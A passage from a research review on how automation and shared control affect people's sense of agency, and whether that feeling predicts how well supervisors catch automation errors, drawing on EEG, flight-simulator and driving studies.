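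The first experiment measured theta activity in 30 people. Theta is a brain rhythm of about four to seven cycles per second that tends to strengthen over the middle of the forehead when people need to adjust what they are doing. Theta activity after the result was stronger when participants had chosen freely, whether they won or lost.

An alternative explanation was that participants could use the result of a free choice to choose better next time but had no use for the result of a forced one. To test this, the second experiment, with 37 people, included forced choices whose results helped with later decisions and forced choices whose results did not. Theta power was 0.72 decibels higher after free choices than after forced choices with useful results (d = 1.04), and 0.86 decibels higher than after those without (d = 1.25). The two forced conditions did not differ reliably. An earlier brain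 response, about a tenth of a second after the result, was also larger after free choices (d = 0.64). Another response, which normally differs between gains and losses, did so only after free choices.

These effects are large, and the usefulness of the results does not seem to explain them. Participants also reported feeling less control over the results in the forced blocks, although their chances of winning after picking the better item were the same.

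But participants learned equally well in the free blocks and the useful forced ones. The conference abstract *Sense of agency increases the neurophysiological impact of positive and negative action* (Giersiepen, Schütz-Bosbach and Kaiser, 2024) suggested that stronger processing of feedback might help people with high felt agency reach their goals. Giersiepen was more cautious in a later thesis, arguing that if these brain responses reflect learning from feedback, they cannot explain why agency sometimes improves performance, because learning was equal. People may instead find choosing rewarding in itself, so a win is more pleasant and a loss more unpleasant when the choice was their own.

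The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since participants usually knew the better item after a quarter of each block. On the present evidence, though, a manipulation can raise felt agency and strengthen the brain's response to results by one standard deviation without measurably improving performance. That is a good reason not to use these responses as a substitute for counting the errors people catch.

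Participants in the free-choice blocks had actual control over which item they picked, so the experiments varied real control as well as felt agency. This is more like giving a code reviewer real options than adding a screen that has no effect on the code.

### Blaming the system

Performance suffered in an experiment by Grote, Schneider and colleagues (2026), reported in *Sense of Agency as a Gate for Cognitive Control*. Thirty-five people judged colours and received feedback that was truthful, made some errors look like their own, or made errors look like the system's. *When Control Slips Away*, an earlier abstract by Grote, describes the planned task. Participants would see a field of pixels in two colours and press a key to say which was more common. In one condition, the feedback would mark a third of their correct answers wrong. In another, the system would appear to malfunction and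 alter a third of their correct answers.

People were slower and less accurate when errors seemed to come from the system than when feedback was truthful. To find out why, the researchers fitted a diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual build-up of evidence until it reaches a boundary. The rate of build-up reflects how well the person extracts evidence from the display, and the distance to the boundary reflects how cautious they are. The model also estimates the time spent on everything else, such as seeing the display and moving the finger. When the system seemed to be at fault, evidence built up more slowly and these other steps took longer, but the boundary did not change. Participants had become worse at the task, rather than more cautious or more willing to trade accuracy for speed.

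EEG rhythms that normally weaken as people get ready for a task weakened less in this condition, which suggests that participants were paying less attention and preparing less to respond. Their answers to questions about what they were thinking showed a similar decline.

This is the engagement account's most encouraging result for oversight because it concerns accuracy as well as brain activity. The slower build-up of evidence roughly corresponds to lower sensitivity in signal detection theory. A reviewer might likewise read the next piece of code less carefully if an AI agent keeps overwriting their corrections.

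However, a system that alters correct answers takes away the feeling of control and also makes feedback less reliable and effort less worthwhile. Either of the last two changes could reduce attention even if felt agency had no effect. The planned design includes a better comparison, between its two misleading conditions. If a third of correct answers come out wrong in both, the rate of false results is the same and the main difference is what the errors are blamed on. The published conference abstract instead describes the decline in performance under system errors relative to truthful feedback. It gives no effect sizes, and a full paper does not yet seem to have followed.

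It also found that theta activity after people's own errors was strongest when their sense of agency was intact, as the engagement account would predict. But misleading feedback increased theta activity when an action and its feedback conflicted, which complicates that account. Participants who had reason to doubt the system may have become more alert to its inconsistencies, which a supervisor needs to notice.

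### The same control, a different feeling

In *Did I Do That?*, Hoogeveen, Schjoedt and van Elk (2018) came closer to changing felt agency alone. They told participants that a brain-stimulation device would improve their performance in one part of the experiment and impair it in another. A third part, without stimulation, was the control. But the device was never active during the task, so participants caused all their errors themselves.

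Participants reported the direction of a faint arrow surrounded by others that sometimes pointed the opposite way. After each error, they rated how much the device had influenced their response. The researchers reversed this scale, so that 7 meant full agency over the error. They also measured how much larger the early brain response was after errors than after correct answers. The analysis included 23 people.

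| What participants expected | Agency over errors (1 to 7) | Extra brain response to errors (microvolts) | Errors on hard trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stimulation | 6.82 | 6.69 | 27.9% |
| Improvement | 5.09 | 7.90 | 25.5% |
| Impairment | 4.04 | 6.03 | 25.5% |

The error response was strongest when participants expected the supposed stimulation to improve their performance, even though they felt less agency over their errors than in the control condition. The response did not differ reliably between the impairment and control conditions. If felt agency determined the strength of the response, both kinds of supposed stimulation should have weakened it. Surprise explains the results better, since an error is more unexpected for someone who thinks a device is helping them.

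Differences between participants give the engagement account some support. In the impairment condition, participants who blamed the device more tended to have a smaller brain response to their errors, with a correlation of 0.60. With only 23 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.81. The researchers found no reliable correlation in the other two conditions and described this analysis as exploratory.

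The direction of cause is also unclear, because the brain response came about a tenth of a second after the error and the rating came later. Someone whose brain responded only weakly to an error may have found it easier to believe that the device caused it.

Accuracy and speed did not differ between the conditions. The researchers adjusted the time allowed for answers to keep accuracy steady, but the time people needed did not differ either. The experiment could not show whether felt agency helps people notice errors, because a screen appeared after every mistake.

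In a third experiment, Giersiepen had people steer through a task with varying amounts of interference, then gave them good, neutral or bad feedback unrelated to their performance. Bad feedback lowered their sense of control more than good feedback raised it, so a false alarm might change a supervisor's felt agency more than a false message of success.

### Watching a machine make the error

Participants in all these experiments mostly monitored the results of their own actions or choices. Supervisors have to notice mistakes made by something else, and the brain treats the two differently.

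Gomez-Andres, Cerda-Company and colleagues (2024) compared them directly in *Decoding agency attribution using single trial error-related brain potentials*. Twenty-three people held joysticks beneath a screen that hid their hands and showed a pair of virtual hands. The virtual hands normally copied their movements, but in a tenth of the trials in some blocks, the participant pressed the correct button and the opposite virtual hand moved.

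The participants' own errors produced the usual early negative dip, while the errors of the virtual hands produced a positive wave several hundred milliseconds later. A computer program could tell the two patterns apart from the recording of a single trial. So the brain can register that a machine has done something other than what its user did. In this task, though, participants had just pressed a button and knew exactly which hand should move, whereas people reading an AI's output seldom have such a precise expectation.

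Participants in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022) had to work out the right answer themselves. They watched an aircraft fly towards an obstacle on a radar display. The automation announced whether it would turn left or right, and other obstacles on the display determined whether that was safe. The simulation then froze, and after a second the participant judged the decision correct or wrong. Each person supervised 300 decisions over two days, 40% of which were wrong.

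The researchers analysed recordings from 18 people. Theta activity was stronger for the automation's errors than for its correct decisions, much as it is for people's own errors. But the averaged brain response was smaller for errors across much of the head, the opposite of what the researchers had expected from simpler tasks. The pattern of larger brain responses to errors may therefore not hold when people supervise something more like a real system.

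In an earlier experiment by the same group, the P300, a brain response that researchers link to attention, was smaller when people watched a machine make an error than when they watched a person make one. Somon and colleagues relate this to complacency towards automation. It might also reflect that observers feel less similar to a machine or empathise with it less, neither of which is the same as felt agency.

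The aircraft task records whether people recognise a machine's errors, which most of the agency experiments do not. But it did not manipulate felt agency, and participants' verdicts did not affect the aircraft's course. It was also unlike difficult real-world supervision, because errors were frequent and the simulation paused until participants answered. A real operator may have to notice one rare fault in a display that keeps moving.

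A modest change would make the experiment a direct test. In half the blocks, participants could choose between two avoidance programs that in fact behaved identically, and they would rate their control before the first decision. If they became more sensitive to wrong turns in those blocks, that would provide the evidence now missing for the engagement account. Making the errors realistically rare would be harder. At an error rate of 5%, 300 decisions would include only 15 wrong ones, too few to measure one person's sensitivity precisely, so the experiment would need many more participants or much longer sessions.

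## Simulator studies of people supervising automation

Participants in an aircraft simulator can do something close to a supervisor's real job, watching a radar display while an autopilot steers around obstacles, with little to do for long stretches. Researchers at France's national aerospace laboratory have used such tasks to study whether automation weakens felt agency, and whether people who feel less agency then disengage and miss the system's failures. Most of their evidence is about whether automation weakens felt agency, and very little is about missed failures.

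### Four levels of autopilot

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) reports the experiment that began this work. Thirteen people from the laboratory, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, followed a simulated aircraft along a planned route. On each trial, another aircraft appeared in its path. Avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. The autopilot did more of these steps in some blocks of trials than in others.

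| Condition | Detects the conflict | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | System | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | System | System | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and entry | System | System | System | Person |
| Full automatic control | System | System | System | System |

A message showing whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict then appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the command took effect. Participants estimated this delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. After each block of nine trials, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 (no causal involvement) to 3 (strong involvement).

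The estimates grew longer and the ratings fell with each step up in automation. Longer estimates mean weaker intentional binding, so both measures suggested less felt agency. At the shortest delay, however, automation made no reliable difference to the estimates.

For each participant, the researchers also correlated the two measures across the four levels and found an average correlation of −0.84. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because each correlation rests on four pairs of numbers and both measures changed steadily with automation. Suppose someone's ratings fall from 3 to 2, 1 and 0 while their estimates rise from 1.0 seconds to 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6. The correlation is −0.98. But the number of steps the person carried out also falls from 3 to 2, 1 and 0, so it correlates just as strongly with the estimates. If missed failures also rose with each level, the ratings would predict them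 no better than the autopilot's level of automation would.

The experiment did not measure missed failures. The system put a red circle around every conflicting aircraft in all four conditions, so participants did not have to find the danger. Berberian and colleagues planned to test whether systems that produce a stronger feeling of agency also produce better performance. They added that airline passengers hope the pilot feels in personal control, and that researchers could now check whether the pilot does.

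### Announcing what the system will do

Two members of that team joined a later attempt to restore the sense of agency. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (2018), Le Goff, Rey and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants received messages about what an aircraft's automation was about to do. The researchers expected the messages to increase control, acceptance of the system and performance. They report that the messages improved acceptance and performance, and conclude that the approach could help keep operators' sense of control high.

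Their abstract does not define performance, which might mean catching the automation's mistakes or doing some other part of the task well. Either way, the result would be hard to interpret, because a message about the next manoeuvre gives the operator information as well as a feeling of agency. Suppose the autopilot is about to turn left into a second obstacle. An operator who reads "turning left" can look left before the turn begins and object in time, while one without the message has to infer the plan from the aircraft's movement. The message would help even if it had no effect on how the operator felt. It would also let the operator predict the manoeuvre more precisely, and on the comparator model a successful prediction raises felt agency. The information would then cause both the better performance and the stronger sense of agency, as in the common-cause account.

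*The Influence of Sharing Intentions of Driving Assistance System*, by Okitsu, Wen and colleagues, examined situations in which an assistance system did something the driver had not intended. When a voice announced the system's decision, drivers felt more agency, trusted the system more and drove better. The study measured driving performance rather than oversight, and the announcements also told drivers what the car was going to do, so the improvement may not have come from their greater sense of agency.

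Le Goff's experiments changed what operators knew, so they did not isolate the effect of sense of agency. Pagliari and colleagues therefore go too far in citing them as showing that a reduced sense of agency directly affects whether operators accept a system. Acceptance is also not always desirable in an overseer. Someone who becomes more willing to accept the system's decisions, without getting better at telling good ones from bad ones, will miss more errors.

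### Explained and unreliable assistants

*Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants avoided an obstacle. In some conditions they chose which direction to take, and in others the system imposed a choice. The researchers also varied whether the system displayed how confident it was in its decision.

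When the system displayed its confidence, participants felt a stronger sense of agency, were more confident in the decision and performed better. The same was true when the system made the choice, which is the reverse of the earlier autopilot result. Performance in such a task means avoiding the obstacle. The researchers tested whether felt agency was associated with confidence and acceptance, but not whether it predicted detection of system errors.

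Participants also reported how much mental effort they had put into the task. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, recall that reported effort fell when the system displayed its confidence, although felt agency rose. They suggest that the display helped people decide how much effort the task needed. Adjusting effort this way is sensible if the system's confidence is accurate, as it was in this experiment. If a system displayed high confidence when it was wrong, the reassurance account would give reason to fear that people would feel more agency while making less effort. But felt agency and reported effort both rose on harder trials, so higher felt agency was not consistently associated with either more or less effort.

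The 2023 experiment varied the assistant's reliability so that, on average, it performed worse than the participants, about as well, or better. Forty people took part, and the analysis included 34. They watched a cloud of moving dots for 0.8 seconds, judged whether it was heading left or right, and pressed a key to avoid it. In half the trials, the assistant chose the direction and participants had to follow its choice. The assistant displayed its confidence in half the trials.

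A sound followed each key press, and participants estimated the interval between the two. The researchers did not ask participants to rate their sense of agency because someone who had just reported feeling in control might feel obliged to call the system acceptable.

| | Low reliability | Medium reliability | High reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived minus actual interval (ms) | −159 | −146 | −127 |
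| Correct choices when participants chose | 78.3% | 79.9% | 83.2% |
| Agreement with imposed choices (1 to 8) | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Rated usefulness (0 to 100) | 45 | 55 | 67 |

A more negative number in the first row means stronger binding. By this measure, participants felt the most agency with the least reliable system, but they also made the fewest correct choices with it. A less reliable system gives worse hints, so the drop in correct choices doesn't show that agency did harm.

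Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted the pattern in the first row. They argue that people pay more attention when they cannot rely on the system, and that intentional binding reflects this extra attention. If they are right, alertness strengthens the sense of agency, which need not make anyone more alert in turn. But the explanation does not cover all of their results. When the system did not display its confidence, binding was stronger if the system chose (−156 milliseconds) than if participants chose freely (−121), which is odd for a measure of control.

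The agreement ratings come closest to measuring error detection. Participants agreed less with the choices of less reliable systems, so they could tell a poor assistant from a good one. But they learned after every trial whether the answer had been right, so they could have formed a low opinion of a system without recognising any particular mistake at the time. The averages also combine ratings of right and wrong choices, so they do not measure how well participants told the two apart.

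The researchers' data are public, and each participant followed the system in 216 trials. Someone could use those trials to calculate how well each person's agreement separated wrong choices from right ones, then check whether people with stronger binding did better. The binding scores would have to come from earlier trials to rule out the readout account.

### Mind wandering under automation

Disengagement is the step that should connect lost agency to missed failures, and two longer experiments studied it by asking people what they were thinking about. In the first, *Influence of automation on mind wandering frequency in sustained attention* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018), 17 people guided a drone around obstacles in one 45-minute session and supervised an autopilot doing so in another. In the supervised session, they clicked to acknowledge each of the autopilot's manoeuvres, so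 they made about as many clicks as in the manual one. About every two minutes, a question appeared on a second screen, and participants reported where their attention had been at that moment.

Participants reported thinking about something unrelated to the task in almost half of their answers. This share was similar under manual control and automation for the first 20 minutes, then rose under automation but stayed steady under manual control.

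Gouraud and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. Participants may have become complacent, concluding that the autopilot did not need them because it had made no mistakes so far. They may also have lost their sense of agency. Because they could only acknowledge what the autopilot did, they may have felt less in control, lost motivation and a sense of responsibility, and turned to their own thoughts. The experiment did not measure felt agency, and the researchers say further work must separate the two explanations.

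The timing fits complacency better than lost agency. The autopilot made the decisions from the first minute, so if this lowers felt agency at once, minds should have wandered more from the start. Trust that grows as the autopilot keeps getting things right would better explain the 20-minute delay. Lost agency could also explain it if motivation declines slowly, but that is an extra assumption. The autopilot made only one error in the supervised session, at the end of the third ten-minute block, so there were too few errors to measure anyone's error detection.

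The second experiment tested whether an autopilot's reliability affects how much its supervisors' minds wander. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, had 16 people supervise an autopilot that steered to the wrong side in 27 of 67 encounters in one session and 5 of 67 in the other. Trust averaged 2.9 out of 5 with the error-prone autopilot and 3.8 with the better one. Participants reported thoughts unrelated to the task in 30% of answers in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten, but this rise did not differ reliably between the sessions, and trust ratings did not predict it. These results count against complacency as the explanation. The researchers suggest that complacency may need more time to develop than the experiment allowed, or that a loss of agency might explain why automation makes minds wander. They again did not measure felt agency.

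This result probably doesn't support the lost-agency explanation. Participants could order an emergency descent when they saw a collision coming, and they ordered about 23 correct descents per session with the error-prone autopilot and about 5 with the better one. They therefore had many more chances to change what the aircraft did with the error-prone autopilot, and probably felt more agency. If felt agency governed mind wandering, their minds should have wandered less, but the experiment found no such difference. With only 16 participants, however, it could easily have missed a modest effect of either trust or agency.

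Participants caught 87% of the errors in the session with 27 errors and 92% in the session with 5. (The paper prints these results under the opposite conditions, but they fit the number of errors in each session only when swapped.) An orange circle appeared around any obstacle the drone was about to hit, so participants had a visual cue to these errors. The researchers warn that they did not design the experiment to study performance. The experiment could not show whether mind wandering was related to missed errors, because participants missed none of the wrong turns that came shortly before a question about their attention.

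### Disengagement and falling vigilance

A supervisor's attention can fail because nothing has happened for a while or because the shift has been long. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) used people's eye movements to try to tell these two causes apart. Twelve people monitored an autopilot for about 90 minutes on a display of altitude, speed, heading and flap position. When one of these values changed by more than a set amount, they had to judge the autopilot's action correct if the change was in the same direction as the previous one, and wrong if it was in the opposite direction.

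Changes came between 8 and 92 seconds apart. The researchers assumed that longer waits would make people disengage and that more time on the whole task would reduce their vigilance. People responded more slowly after longer waits, with an estimated difference of roughly a quarter of a second between the shortest and longest wait.

After longer waits, participants also moved their eyes less and looked at each spot for longer. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and their eyelids seemed to droop, though this last effect was less certain. A computer program used these signs to predict whether a person's next response would be fast or slow, but it was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

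When participants answered, their accuracy was about 90% and did not change reliably with the length of the wait or the time on task. They gave no answer on about a tenth of trials, and the researchers removed these from the analysis. These are probably the most important trials for oversight, because someone who does not notice a change cannot judge it. The analysis does not show whether long waits made participants fail to respond more often.

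Ficarella and colleagues did not measure felt agency either. But participants approved or rejected the autopilot's actions throughout, and they still slowed down after long waits, so people can become less ready without any change in their formal authority. The eye movements also suggest a way to test the lost-agency explanation. If a weaker feeling of control causes disengagement, lowering that feeling should make people look around less and dwell longer on each spot, even early in a session, before they start blinking more.

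### Handing control back to a driver

The out-of-the-loop problem is most dangerous when the machine hands control back to the person. A Level 3 automated car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. *Examining Drivers’ Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a driving-simulator experiment with 33 people on how such transfers of control affect drivers' sense of agency. The researchers also studied how dangerous the situation seemed to drivers, how much they trusted the car and whether they agreed with its decisions to hand over. These are all drivers' impressions, and the obvious next step would be to relate them to how quickly and safely each driver took over.

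Some researchers already think it likely that people's sense of agency is related to how well they oversee automation. In *Investigating the relationship between driver's sense of agency and EEG*, Yun, Wen and colleagues mention earlier reports that people respond more slowly to events when their sense of agency is low. Pagliari and colleagues describe a study where drivers using cruise control took longer to brake in an emergency than drivers who controlled their own speed. In another study they cite, the car's reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and watch the road, but some still failed to stop the car from hitting an object.

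Pagliari and colleagues use both driving studies to argue that reduced control makes drivers disengage, but as they describe the studies, neither measured felt agency. Both results may also have other explanations. A driver on cruise control may have a foot away from the pedals, which would delay braking regardless of what the driver felt. The drivers who were watching the road may have expected the car to brake for itself.

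No study seems to have correlated supervisors' felt agency with how well they took over or with the failures they missed. More than a decade after the autopilot experiment, no one has yet run the promised test of whether feeling in control improves performance on these parts of oversight.

### Lost agency and its rivals

The argument that a loss of felt agency causes the out-of-the-loop problem mostly combines two findings: automation often lowers felt agency, and people who supervise automation are often slow to notice its failures. Automation could cause both effects without one causing the other. A 2025 doctoral project outline from ONERA, the aerospace laboratory behind many of these experiments, still described felt agency as a proposed explanation for operators' difficulties. The main alternative explanations are workload, trust and situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing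 and will do next).

Workload alone can change measures of agency. In *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021) asked 180 people to reproduce the interval between a key press and a tone while they remembered two or eight letters. On average, the reproduced interval was 29 milliseconds too short when people decided when to press, 31 too long when the computer prompted the press, and 84 too long when the computer triggered the tone. The number of letters mattered only when the computer prompted the press, where the interval was 2 milliseconds too long with two letters and 61 too long with eight, although people had the same control. *Human-machine sense of agency* (2021), a related article by the same researchers, used shorter delays and found stronger binding with less automation and a lighter load.

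Overload might make a supervisor both feel less in control and miss a failure. Too little work could do the same by causing boredom. In the experiment that compared manual and automated sessions, participants rated their workload at 6.7 out of 20 under manual control and 4.9 under automation. Gouraud and colleagues argue that workload cannot explain why minds wandered more as the automated session went on, because the ratings stayed low. But participants rated workload only once per session, at the end, so the ratings cannot show whether it changed during the session.

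Trust can explain why people's minds began to wander only after the autopilot had worked well for some time, but not why they wandered about as much with an autopilot that people trusted much less. Complacency might still matter for professionals with thousands of hours on a reliable system, whom these experiments did not study. Even the better autopilot failed in 7% of encounters, which makes it far less reliable than the systems such professionals learn to depend on.

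Situation awareness has the simplest connection to error detection, since a supervisor who does not know which way the aircraft should turn cannot recognise a wrong turn. It is also the simplest explanation for the results of the experiments in which systems announced what they would do next, because the announcements gave supervisors this kind of knowledge.

Losing the sense of agency could still cause poor situation awareness, in which case the two explanations would be compatible. A supervisor who feels that nothing depends on them may stop scanning the display, lose track of the aircraft and then miss the wrong turn. Evidence for this would be that felt agency falls before the supervisor loses track, and that scanning recovers when the feeling returns without any new information. Researchers have measured workload and trust alongside mind wandering, but they did not measure felt agency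 in these experiments.

Most of the equipment for a first test already exists from the experiment with the unreliable autopilot. Participants encountered 27 errors in one session and answered questions about their attention, trust and mental effort every two minutes. Researchers could also ask how much control participants felt, then test whether they miss more errors after that feeling drops, and whether the drop still predicts misses after adjusting for trust and effort. They would need to remove the orange warning circle, so that participants had to judge each turn for themselves, and record false alarms as well as misses.

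They would also need many more participants to find out whether people who generally feel more agency are better at catching errors. If a study of 16 people found a correlation of 0.3 between the two, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.69. A study would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

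## Shared-control experiments in which assistance changes the feeling of control

The autopilot in the simulator studies took over whole steps of the job, and people felt less agency with each step they lost. Many assistance systems instead share control with the person. For example, a driver keeps turning the wheel while the car adjusts the steering, so the car's path depends on both. In laboratory versions, called shared-control tasks, the experimenter sets how much of the result comes from the person and then asks how much control the person felt. People's answers often depend more on how well things turned out than on how much they contributed.

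### How a shared-control task works

The joystick task that Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) describe in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* shows the principle most clearly. Participants tried to keep a thin cursor on the centre of a white bar that moved unpredictably from side to side. The computer worked out where the joystick alone would put the cursor, then drew it nearer to the centre. If p is the position the joystick calls for, t is the centre of the bar and a is the level of automation, the cursor appears at

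x = (1 − a)p + at

At a = 0 the participant has complete control, and at a = 1 the cursor stays on the centre whatever the participant does. If the joystick alone would put the cursor 100 pixels off centre, the cursor appears 67 pixels off at 33% automation and 10 pixels off at 90%. A negative level hinders the participant, so at −33% the cursor would appear 133 pixels off.

### Success raises felt agency

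Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) used a different kind of help in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*. Seventeen students steered a moving dot into a square with the left and right arrow keys. The dot turned 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds after each key press. In half the trials, whenever the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored any key press that would have turned it away. The researchers warned the students that the dot might sometimes be slow or out of their control, but did not mention the help.

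The computer discarded 32% of key presses at the shortest delay, 44% at the middle one and 50% at the longest. Yet the students rated their control over the dot higher with this help than without it (partial η² = 0.36, a large effect by convention). Only one student noticed that many key presses had no effect.

Help raised the ratings of control at the two longer delays but not at 100 milliseconds. Wen and colleagues argue that when the dot responds quickly, people can compare each key press with its effect, and so rely less on success as a guide. But help did not measurably improve performance at 100 milliseconds either, so there was no extra success to raise the ratings. The more striking result is that the students felt no less in control at this delay even though they lost nearly a third of their commands.

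A statistical model of the results suggested that help affected felt agency only by improving performance. The researchers concede that the model cannot establish cause, because they measured performance and felt agency but manipulated neither. Felt agency also depended on more than performance. With help at 400 milliseconds, students did about as well as they did without help at 100 milliseconds, but they felt less in control.

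The students may not have been mistaken. Those who wanted the dot in the square lost nothing they wanted when the computer discarded a wrong turn, and they may have been rating their control over reaching the square. Control over the goal differs from control over each movement, as in Haggard's example of booking a trip with one click. The rating doesn't measure how many of a person's commands took effect.

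Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, tested the effect of success alone. Participants steered a dot to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue, and the target's colour when the dot arrived decided whether the trial counted as a success. They reported more control after successes than after failures, although their steering was almost the same.

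Knowing about the help does not remove the effect. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) reports that Inoue, Takeda and Kimura replicated the dot result in 2017 with participants who knew the computer was assisting them. Pagliari and colleagues describe earlier work in which people's agency ratings followed their performance even when they knew that outside factors largely determined that performance. However, people who know they are being helped may still not know which of their commands the computer discarded.

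### A threshold at 90% automation

In the joystick task, Ueda and colleagues could raise the level of automation in steps. They ran two experiments with 30 participants each and did not tell the participants about the automation. Participants had to keep moving the joystick, because the cursor vanished if they stopped for more than a second. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had had over the cursor and how well they had done.

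| Level of automation | Felt control compared with manual control | Size of difference (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| −66% | Lower | 0.75 |
| −33% | No reliable difference | 0.44 |
| 33% | Higher | 0.65 |
| 66% | No reliable difference | 0.39 |
| 80% | No reliable difference | 0.33 |
| 85% | No reliable difference | 0.32 |
| 90% | No reliable difference | 0.26 |
| 95% | Lower | 0.54 |
| 100% | Lower | 0.58 and 0.64 |

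In Ueda and colleagues' summary, felt agency rises with automation and starts to decline above 90%. However, the rise above manual control was reliable only at 33% automation. The better supported finding is that people felt about as much control when the computer removed 90% of their error as when it removed none. They rated their own performance far higher with 90% automation than with manual control (d = 2.02).

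Participants' actual steering seems to have got worse. In the published example recordings, the joystick strayed further from the bar as automation increased. Participants couldn't see this because the screen showed only the corrected cursor. At 90% automation, a cursor 10 pixels off centre means the joystick is 100 pixels off, so the visible error would become ten times as large if the assistance suddenly stopped. At 95%, it would become twenty times as large. The researchers never switched the assistance off during a trial, so they did not find out how people would have coped.

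Ueda and colleagues explain the threshold by combining the comparator model with cue integration. At low levels of automation, people have only a vague idea of where their own movements would have put the cursor, so they judge their control by the good result. At 95% automation, the mismatch between where they expected the cursor to go and where it went is too large to overlook. If so, the threshold should depend on the machine. Ueda and colleagues expect it to be higher for a vehicle such as a tanker, which responds so slowly that the person steering can hardly predict what each movement will do.

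Assistance can also reduce the feeling of control. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review, describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. People still showed intentional binding with mild help, but much less with medium or high help. They were aware that the amount of help varied.

### Feeling responsible for what the machine did

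*Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2020) reports an experiment in which 27 people watched a circle cross a screen and pressed a key to brake it. In three quarters of the trials, the circle stopped automatically whatever they did. Participants knew this would happen in some trials, but not which ones. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 100 to what extent they had stopped the circle themselves.

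The circle stopped either abruptly or gradually, with or without a target square on the screen. A gradual stop and a visible target each lowered the ratings when participants controlled the brake and raised them when they did not. With both features present, the difference in ratings between real and illusory control was no longer statistically reliable (p = 0.067).

The researchers present the two features as ways of maintaining felt agency under automation, but the gradual stop seems to have worked by making it harder for people to tell whether they were in control. People could see whether the circle stopped abruptly when they expected it to, but they could not easily see when gradual braking had begun. In trials with a target where participants pressed the key only after the automatic brake had come on, they gave an average rating of 24 if the stop was abrupt and 55 if it was gradual.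 The 55 is close to the 49 they gave when they had pressed the key before a gradual automatic stop.

Ratings in the automatic trials were also higher when the circle overlapped the target, although chance decided where it stopped.

In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) ran three experiments, each with 24 people, that added a signal unrelated to braking. In the first two, the circle stopped automatically in 86% of trials, and in half of these it flashed white when participants pressed the key. The flash raised their ratings of how much they had stopped the circle themselves from 5.82 to 6.08 out of 10 in the first experiment, and from 5.07 to 5.51 in the second. A flash at a random moment lowered the ratings from 5.91 to 5.54. When a white square appeared above the circle at the key press, the ratings did not reliably change.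 Apparently, the signal raised ratings only when the circle itself changed at the moment of the key press.

These effects are small, and they disappeared in the third experiment, where participants always controlled the brake. A delay between the key press and the brake had a much larger effect. With a half-second delay, participants who had stopped the circle themselves rated their control at about 4.1, lower than the average ratings in the automatic trials of the first two experiments. The comparison is rough because different people took part, but it suggests that a slow response can reduce felt agency more than having no control.

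Nakashima and Kumada also found that people whose ratings fell most under automation gained most from the flash (r = 0.43). They suggest that such responses might help people who feel least involved. But they calculated both the fall and the gain by subtracting the same rating, the one for automatic trials without a flash. Random error in that rating would push both scores in the same direction, so the correlation could appear even if the flash helped everyone equally.

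### Why the autopilot had the opposite effect

The autopilot's users performed a few separate actions, whereas people in the dot and joystick tasks acted continuously, even when their actions had little effect. People in those tasks could also watch their success build up, while the autopilot's users learned the result from a message at the end. The autopilot's users could see exactly which steps it had taken over, but people in the other tasks had to guess whether anything was helping them.

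The most important of these differences is probably whether people can tell which part of the result is theirs. Felt agency tends to follow their contribution when they can tell, and success when they can't. This would explain why felt agency fell at 95% automation, and why an abrupt automatic stop reduced it more than a gradual one. It also fits a study Wen and colleagues describe, in which operators controlled a construction machine remotely. They felt nearly as much agency as under manual control when the system blended an ideal path with their own, but much less when it steered towards the goal in a way that gave them poor feedback about their own movements.

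Some results fit the explanation less well. In *Swarm UIs*, Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues (2026) studied interfaces made of many small moving modules. Across three experiments with nine levels of assistance, more assistance reduced felt agency regardless of task difficulty. In the dot task, by contrast, help raised felt agency only when long delays made steering difficult. None of these experiments varied continuous action, visible success and knowledge of the help separately, so the explanation remains an inference.

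The joystick results are a problem for using felt agency to predict oversight quality. An operator who does all the steering may give the same rating as one whose computer removes 90% of the error, so a manager cannot tell from the ratings which operator is more involved or which would cope better if the computer failed.

A change in one person's score is also hard to interpret. Between −66% and 66% automation, participants tended to feel more control when they thought they were performing better. At 80% and above, the relation was weakly negative (p = 0.06). So a falling score could mean that the assistance has started to fail, or that it has become so complete that the person notices how little they are doing, and a supervisor would need to respond to these in opposite ways.

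### Assistance in the car

Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, tested shared control in a driving simulator. Nineteen men drove along a road until another car overtook them, cut in and suddenly slowed down. In half of the 40 trials, the participant's car braked automatically 0.1 seconds later, compared with about 0.7 seconds for drivers in pilot tests. The researchers did not tell participants about the assistance.

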